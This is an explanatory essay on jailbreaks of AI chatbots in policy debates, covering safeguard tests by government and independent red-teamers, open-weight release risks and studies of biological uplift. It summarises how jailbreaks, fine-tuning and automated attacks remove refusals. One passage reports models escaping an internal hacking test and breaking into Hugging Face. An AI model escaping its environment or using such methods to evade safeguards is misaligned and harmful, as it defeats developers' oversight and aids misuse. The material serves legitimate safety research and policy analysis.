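# Jailbreaks in AI policy debates: misuse risk, open weights and the claim that every model is jailbreakable

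## What did the UK institute find in 2024, and does it still hold?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that gets it to do what its developer built safeguards to prevent. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a bank. Many developers also add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They also monitor accounts, ban some users, and reserve the riskiest abilities for customers whose identity they have checked. A prompt that gets a model to comply may still be blocked by a classifier, so it matters which of these layers a tester attacked.

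A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests to a given model. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because a serious project takes many exchanges with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn has to spend effort finding every one and gets worse work out of the model.

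Classifiers and account bans protect closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service or a partner's. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and whoever runs it can switch off the outer safeguards. Another common term in the debate is uplift, which means how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with the other tools they have. A jailbreak gives no uplift if it extracts only what a search engine would have found, even if it completely defeats the safeguards.

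### The test of May 2024

On 20 May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its first technical blog post. The institute had tested five language models already in public use, which it identified only by colour. It reported how well the safeguards held for four of them (Red, Purple, Blue and Green).

AISI tested each model on two sets of harmful questions. One was HarmBench, a public benchmark by other researchers. AISI developed the other set privately, using requests for harmful information that a legitimate user would hardly ever need. Results on the private set are more informative because a developer can train a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident.

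AISI put each set of questions to the models with and without a jailbreak, using one jailbreak of its own for each model. It described these attacks as relatively basic. They needed only a prompt template or a short procedure that software could automate, and they went through the standard programming interface. The researchers tuned each attack on a small batch of questions and measured it on separate ones, so a high score could not come from fitting the attack to the test. An automated grader and human experts judged whether the model had complied.

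Without an attack, most of the models had fairly low compliance rates (the share of harmful requests a model answers instead of refusing). Green, however, answered up to 28% of the private questions without a jailbreak. With the attack, all four models complied at least once in five tries on almost every question in both sets.

"At least once in five tries" is a demanding standard for a defender. If a model complies on 40% of independent tries, the chance that it refuses all five times is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so it complies at least once about 92% of the time. A model that complies on only 10% of tries still does so at least once in five about 41% of the time. The measure suits an attacker who can keep asking and needs one good answer. It is a poor guide to how often a single try works, which AISI measured separately. The arithmetic also assumes that the model is equally likely to comply on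 every question, but real models tend to refuse more consistently on some subjects than others.

A model can comply and still give a useless answer, and an attack that garbles the prompt might also garble the reply. AISI had no answer key it could report for the harmful questions, so it asked the models harmless questions on related subjects, with and without the attack, and found no substantial drop in correctness. This is indirect evidence against the idea that jailbroken models produce mostly nonsense.

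AISI called the results a snapshot, said they gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe", and warned that models might behave differently in ordinary use. It planned later work that included measuring how plausible it was that users would find and use a given attack, and analysing other layers of safeguards, both of which matter for policy. The test showed that government researchers could get past the defences with simple methods, but AISI published no figure for the time or skill this took. The models of that year were also not dangerous in every field. They matched people with PhD-level training on most of AISI's chemistry and biology questions, but in hacking exercises they could solve problems for high-school students and struggled with those for undergraduates.

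### Harder to break, but unevenly

AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and continued testing. Its main finding on safeguards had barely changed by December 2025, when it reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

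The work needed to jailbreak a model had increased. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, with its red-teamers (testers who pose as attackers) seeking help with biological misuse from each. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI linked the progress to extra layers of defence at several companies, including new kinds of safety training, real-time monitoring and quicker repair of known weaknesses. It expected a novice to need far longer than its own staff.

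Two models are too few to show a trend, though, and both results came from the field that developers defend most heavily. Protection was much less consistent elsewhere, and some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Protection also varied with the subject, partly because a company may build a classifier for only one kind of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Even in fields with safeguards, AISI found that a model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models were also quick to break.

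AISI found little correlation between models' capability and their resistance to jailbreaks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public red-teaming competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into them. If so, weak protection is largely a company's decision, and greater capability alone will not fix it.

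### The record in 2026

Newer results soon cast doubt on the figure of seven hours of expert labour. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Around the end of April it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

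The strongest counter-example came from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Testers had found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 when it launched in June 2026. Within days the US government had ordered a suspension of access over what Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Fable is the more heavily guarded version, for general use, of Anthropic's Mythos model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Mythos. Anthropic was describing its own product, and its claim covered only what people had found after a very short time on the market.

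Some outside evidence supports this. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request failed almost completely. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapt step by step, and the models were more vulnerable to these than the overall averages suggested.

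Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed in June to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and, according to SecurityWeek, replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that its most important safeguards run separately from the model, so overcoming a refusal does not disable them. In July Pliny claimed to have a technique that works on all models. Public confirmation is hard to find. AISI lists no test of the technique among its red-team posts up to 23 November 2026, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions it in the summaries of their September system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model.

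The best comparison between developers also dates from July. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against four leading models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined the blocks at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and experts put together another 500 by hand. The team tried them on requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

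| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. An attacker using FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak of either model, if those tools can find one. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI put the cost for Grok at only $24 in the cyber field. Yet it found no universal jailbreak of the same model in biology, where experts had found ten against its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The unevenness that AISI had described in 2025 therefore persisted, both between companies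 and within a single product. FAR.AI also argued that the weak models could catch up without any new science, because other developers already use the necessary defences.

These figures may already be out of date for Grok. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, a security vendor, ranked the later Grok 4.7 third, above Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Either xAI has tightened its safeguards, or F5's index measures something different from what FAR.AI measured, or both.

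FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the model's launch in July. OpenAI, which had given AISI access to the model and its safeguards, acknowledged that AISI had often developed the jailbreaks within hours and that they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The company worked to reproduce and fix each one, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar attacks. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but AISI had developed one in six hours.

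The two sets of results are compatible because the attackers were so different. AISI's testers had information that a criminal lacks. They could read the reasoning of the system that monitors the model, knew the exact wording of its policy, and saw immediately when a classifier flagged them. FAR.AI excluded every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's behaviour, and Timm and colleagues name Boundary Point Jailbreaking among the exclusions. A clean result on the leaderboard therefore means that a model withstands recombined versions of attacks already in circulation, but it is weak evidence of how the model would fare against a skilled attacker who keeps probing.

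By September both companies were reporting further progress, in terms they had chosen themselves. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This claim is weaker than the one about Fable 5, because it does not rule out less severe universal jailbreaks. The wording echoes Anthropic's effort to grade jailbreaks by the harm they could do. SecurityBrief UK described the draft scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and considers how much capability an attacker gains and how broad the gain is.

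OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still answered about one request in twelve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the logic of AISI's five tries to longer conversations, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. The test ran the model without its classifiers, which an attacker would also have to get past in the full product.

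### Two readings of "every model is jailbreakable"

The claim that every model is jailbreakable can mean that each model can be jailbroken by some attack, or that each can be jailbroken with little effort. People easily confuse the two, but the evidence for them is quite different.

AISI's record is the main support for the first reading. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and in 2026 it found them for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI itself considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model. AISI's results don't prove that the models it has not tested have universal jailbreaks, and Fable 5's developer denies that anyone has found one for that model. But a few weeks or months without a known universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists, given how often determined testers have succeeded with other models.

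The second reading was a fair description of the four models in the May 2024 test, which were vulnerable to basic attacks that software could automate, but it is too sweeping for 2026. Attacking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took little effort. Low-effort methods failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as did the fixed disguises in the June study of Anthropic's models. AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours is also consistent with this, since the effort needed had risen for some models and subjects but hardly at all for others.

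Six hours of a specialist's time costs much less than $14,000 at any ordinary wage, so the main obstacles to jailbreaking the best-defended models are probably skill and the risk that the developer notices the attempts and closes the account, rather than money. Those obstacles hold only while each attacker has to work alone, because a finished jailbreak is text or software that can spread to people who could never have devised it, at least until the developer blocks it. This is why Pliny's July announcement would matter if others confirmed it. A single technique that worked on every model and that anyone could copy would make the second reading true again.

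## Is a closed model that can be jailbroken effectively open?

Expert testers have jailbroken nearly every closed model they have tried. One argument is that developers therefore gain almost nothing by keeping a model's weights private. If attackers can jailbreak closed models, and a jailbroken model is about as capable as the same model without safeguards, then an attacker can get from a closed model whatever an equally capable open-weight model would give. On this view, the closed model is "effectively open".

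AISI's results support both premises for skilled attackers, whose jailbreaks reduce the model's accuracy only slightly. Ordinary jailbreaks do worse. In *Illusory Safety*, a FAR.AI study, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tried a dozen jailbreak prompts on leading models, and most did not fully eliminate refusals. Two of the strongest could also make the answers less useful for doing harm, which the automated grader did not fully detect.

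People who think along these lines reach opposite conclusions. Some conclude that restricting open weights gains little, and others that closed models need rules as strict as those for open ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya comes close to the first view in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), where it writes that vendor safeguards "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". Its main evidence is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running models through an internal hacking test with their refusals turned down. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Murphy and colleagues hold the second view of any model that customers can fine-tune, or train further on their own examples. They want developers to treat each such model, open or closed, as if it were its most dangerous version.

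Neither source relies on jailbreak prompts alone. The two premises wouldn't settle which conclusion is right anyway, because they show at most that open and closed models are alike. Whether to relax the rules for one kind or tighten them for the other depends on how dangerous the models are.

### What a developer keeps

The developer still runs a closed model after someone jailbreaks it, so the model is not equivalent to an open one, even if an attacker can get the same answers from both. The developer can fix the weakness for every user at once, monitor what people ask, and ban accounts. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

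A developer who publishes the weights gives all of this up. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, and that nobody can patch flaws in copies already downloaded. The developer also has no log of what people do with a model they run at home, so there is typically no way to know that someone is using it to plan an attack, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* points out.

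Many users don't have to remove the refusals themselves. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with the guardrails removed. Some models have few guardrails to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks to GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and it refused none of them.

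The essay *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* compares an open model to a pistol left on the table and a closed model to one locked in a cabinet. A burglar can force the cabinet, but that takes time and makes noise. To illustrate the risk of detection, suppose that each failed attempt to jailbreak a closed model carries a 5% chance of a ban. The chance of making 60 failed attempts without a ban is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An attacker running an open-weight model faces no bans and can keep trying for as long as their hardware lasts.

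Attackers can open new accounts. In the same example, a ban comes once in every 20 failed attempts on average, so 60 attempts would use up about three accounts, which is trivial if an account requires only an email address. Bans are a real obstacle only when new accounts are hard to get, for instance because the company checks identities, or when the company can recognise a banned customer who returns. But even when accounts are easy to replace, every flagged attempt gives the developer a sample of the attack to study. Attackers can also still be flagged after a jailbreak works, for as long as they keep using the model.

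These advantages help only if the company uses them. AISI broke closed models from less careful developers, and closed models on lightly guarded subjects, about as quickly as it broke open-weight ones. In those cases, "effectively open" fairly describes how easily an attacker gets in. The difference is that the developer of a closed model can still start defending it.

### Fine-tuning access to closed models

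Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the company's own service. This puts the model between open and closed, because customers can change its behaviour but cannot download its weights.

Murphy and colleagues tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning in early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They added a version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 for comparison. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness, which reflects how specific and convincing the help is. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

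A model can score highly and still give poor answers. One altered version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but the researchers read its answers and found that the attack had destroyed its ability to reason and made its replies much worse. They therefore also read answers from the version behind their headline result and found them typically detailed.

In terms of refusals, the closed models had become as open as the open one. But they still ran on their developers' computers, and the researchers judged that a simple output filter would have protected them against this attack. An attacker who holds a model's weights can run it without such a filter. Murphy and colleagues also warned that nobody knew how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated fine-tuning attacks, so they want companies to assess every fine-tunable model as if it would never refuse a request. Their results are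 nearly two years old and are weak evidence of how well companies guard fine-tuning today, but in December 2025 AISI still listed fine-tuning access as a source of weaknesses that are hard to fix.

### Marginal risk

A government deciding whether to restrict a release needs to know what difference the release would make. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that it should look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. *Open Source Safety*, an online guide to the debate, describes this as comparing the harm that open models enable with what closed models or a web search already allow. An analyst has to name a specific threat, work out how serious it is and how well existing defences work against it, and then look for evidence of what open models add.

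Jailbreaks affect the starting point of that comparison. If attackers can cheaply jailbreak a closed model, an equally capable open-weight model adds less to what they can already do. This more careful version of the "effectively open" argument makes the answer a matter of degree. FAR.AI found GPT-5.6 Sol far costlier to jailbreak than Grok 4.5, so releasing an open-weight equal of Sol would change more for an attacker than releasing one of Grok. Either release would also permanently remove the option of monitoring or patching.

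The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, assessed the marginal risks of open weights in a July 2024 report. According to Longterm Wiki's *Open Source AI Safety*, the NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. By then, studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND had found that models gave no significant uplift for biological misuse over a web search. The NTIA was judging much weaker models than those of 2026, so its advice is poor evidence about the newer ones. Monitoring made sense because the marginal risks could change.

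Özcan and colleagues point to another weakness of comparing a new model with existing ones, which they call a moving target. Each model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved as a whole. OpenAI made such a comparison in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It fine-tuned a version to perform malicious tasks, tested it, and concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks of the release, Özcan and colleagues add, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

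### How much time closed weights buy

Even if a closed model's safeguards work well, they stop mattering for an attacker who can download an equally capable open-weight model, and the wait for one is short. In December 2025, AISI used outside data to put the general gap between closed and open-weight models at four to eight months.

AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. On short exercises, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months before it, though AISI considered this weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally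 refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

The same month, AISI joined its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best US models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack or any of the Chrome tasks.

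The assessment was preliminary and did not express the difference in months. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the US models, so the comparison shows roughly what an attacker would gain from completely jailbreaking the best closed models. That was considerably more than an attacker could get from K3, so in this respect calling a jailbroken closed model "effectively open" understates its danger.

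Later measurements also put the gap at several months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model at hacking. The gap in general ability is smaller, averaging four months since January 2026 according to Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. That figure may exaggerate how useful K3.1 Pro is to a hacker, because its developer, Moonshot, said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

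AISI accepts that safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so it becomes harder to ensure that every such model has safeguards. But strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders know of or expect an ability and when malicious people can make practical use of it. During this period, software companies can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws, and governments can prepare.

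An attacker who can jailbreak the best closed model on the day of its release can use its new abilities immediately, while one who cannot must wait for open-weight models to catch up. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore matters most in the first few months after a new ability appears.

Mishcon de Reya objects that closed weights may give defenders time but do not change the long-term outcome. It says organisations should build systems that stay secure even when attackers have the same AI tools. This is sensible advice, but following it takes time, which AISI says the buffer provides. A few months may be enough to fix a known browser flaw, but are unlikely to be enough to replace old hospital equipment or to develop and distribute a vaccine.

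### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Kimi K3 turned this into a political fight. It came close to the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered measures against open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that these included sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict open models. The letter compares them to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet.

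Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics who suspected the company of wanting a ban, writing that it has never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He does think open weights may carry a higher risk of misuse, because they are very hard to guard or monitor and cannot be withdrawn. But he argues that forbidding US businesses to use them would not help, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Anthropic instead proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

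Part of the case for limiting open models has little to do with safety. One argument is that Chinese open models are a problem of dumping and stolen intellectual property, and evidence about jailbreaks has no bearing on it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes restrictions but describes this trade argument as more plausible than the claim that free models will destroy the incentive to invest in better ones.

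The two sides disagree less about testing than about a ban. Tech Policy Press published the argument that the reasons for government review of the safety controls on closed models also justify reviewing open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for permitting powerful open models by default, but would accept outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary. It also concedes that the controls on closed models measurably lower risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls for stricter conditions on more capable models and would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. The main worry about such tests is their cost, which is harder for a small open-source team to bear than for a rich company. Anthropic would exempt less capable models for this reason.

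Developers can test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. Testers can then compare the capabilities of open and closed models using the same test. A closed model's developer can also count monitoring and patching as reducing risk if testers find that they work, while an open-weight model's developer can count only measures that survive tampering. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be one such measure. AISI saw early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while it retains useful ones, though it was unclear how well the method would work in practice.

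Some observers would rather wait before restricting open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on limits and predicts that governments will react quickly once criminals do serious damage with an open model, so putting political effort into a ban beforehand would be a waste. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by an earlier judgement that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, but a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October has left Lambert nervous about it. A ban imposed after an attack would stop only new releases, and the model the attackers used would remain on every computer it had been copied to.

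## Do jailbreaks enable catastrophic misuse or only embarrass developers?

Delaying attackers by a few months is worthwhile only if the model they want to jailbreak could help them do serious harm. People disagree about whether jailbroken models can do that, and some think jailbreaks matter for a different reason.

### Three positions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers are putting their defences in the wrong place. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email looks like any other email, and the model that writes it has no access to what the link leads to, so the only way to make a model refuse all phishing is to make it refuse to write emails. They argue that biological weapons are similar. Information about creating pathogens is already online, and the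 hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary biology. They would rather put defences where attacks reach their targets, for instance with email scanners.

This position concerns misuse that needs no jailbreak, and its proponents describe jailbreaks themselves as potentially fixable. It is therefore broader than the claim that jailbreaks only produce offensive or freely available text, though it is sometimes reduced to that. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees that many defences belong outside the model but argues that some work best inside it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

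Dario Amodei of Anthropic represents a second position, that jailbreaks become more dangerous as models do. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI could fill in some of the steps towards a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably, and warned that it might be able to fill in all of them within two or three years. Anthropic and OpenAI later acted on this view. Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because its own trials had shown that the model notably helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

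To Scott Alexander, jailbreaks matter because developers failed to prevent them, and what the model says hardly matters. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT launched, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that users had got it to explain how to hotwire a car and do other things OpenAI had tried hard to prevent. He concluded that "the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs". This lack of control is tolerable in a chatbot, but not in a system that runs vital infrastructure or one clever enough to behave well only while someone is watching. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a related case in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, which quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI.

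Jailbreaks show that training does not produce exactly the behaviour a developer wants. They are weaker evidence that a model would act against everyone's wishes, since in a jailbreak a person is working hard to make it misbehave. Alexander also expected OpenAI to reach the usual standard of computer security, where only intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break in. The best-defended models of 2026 are close to that standard.

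### From compliance to a correct answer

Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how much a model helps an attacker, which researchers can partly measure. A jailbreak leads to disaster only if the model complies, its answer is correct, the user can apply it, and someone carries out the practical work. If the answer adds nothing to what the user could have got elsewhere, the disaster may still happen, but the jailbreak makes no difference to it.

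Most jailbreak tests measure only whether the model complies. In its comparison of the 10-minute and 7-hour jailbreaks, AISI cautioned that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Researchers can't easily check whether instructions for a weapon are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and then jailbreaking them. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

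jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Researchers tested eight attacks and measured the "jailbreak tax", the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. They counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals did not inflate the tax. One attack cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 91%, which would take a model from 94% to about 8%, while others barely reduced accuracy. Attacks that worked more often were not clearly better or worse at preserving accuracy, and larger models did not lose less than smaller ones.

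Stronger models have since changed that last result. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models, using multiple-choice science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifier on the three models that had one.

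Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. Jailbreaks did hurt performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning than on simple recall. In a preliminary test where the model had to act over several steps, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%. An attacker using one of these jailbreaks may therefore get a good answer to a single question but still have trouble with a long project.

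### Biology: good plans, hard laboratory work

The evidence that AI helps novices is strongest for written tasks. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery, the laboratory process of producing live virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Their probability of success was higher by a smaller factor, which depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If that group's success rate were 20%, the rate with AI would be about 54%, and if it were 5%, the rate with AI would be about 20%.

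In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on a wider range of work, using eight sets of computer-based biology problems and allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

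Safeguards made little difference in that study, where almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses. As Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted, novices could therefore learn much of what they wanted to know about biology from 2025 models without a jailbreak.

Mistakes matter much more in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants had roughly the access an attacker would have after bypassing those classifiers.

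Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' confidence in their models fell during the trial. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the hands-on steps are the hard part.

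The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. With so few successes in either group, the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They pooled the results from all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step, and the AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

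AISI's laboratory studies point to a larger benefit. In December 2025, AISI reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success. The disagreement is difficult to resolve because AISI had not released detailed figures at the time of its report. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also reports that AI agents beat the typical expert at some laboratory-automation tasks. If machines take over more of the handling, an attacker's lack of manual skill will matter less.

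An attack also needs a target, materials, a way to spread the agent and a way to avoid the police. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested planning across all these stages with a model Amazon had not yet released, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with AI and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

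Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested. Experts rated the instruction in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans as at least equal to an expert's, but for these plans the model gave no material uplift over ordinary internet research. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only estimate how well they would have worked.

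Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial from November 2026 that compared two newer models, the company's own Beam and Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with one of the two. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant and that one participant's result was an outlier. Because the trial compared the models with each other, it cannot show whether either is better than a search engine.

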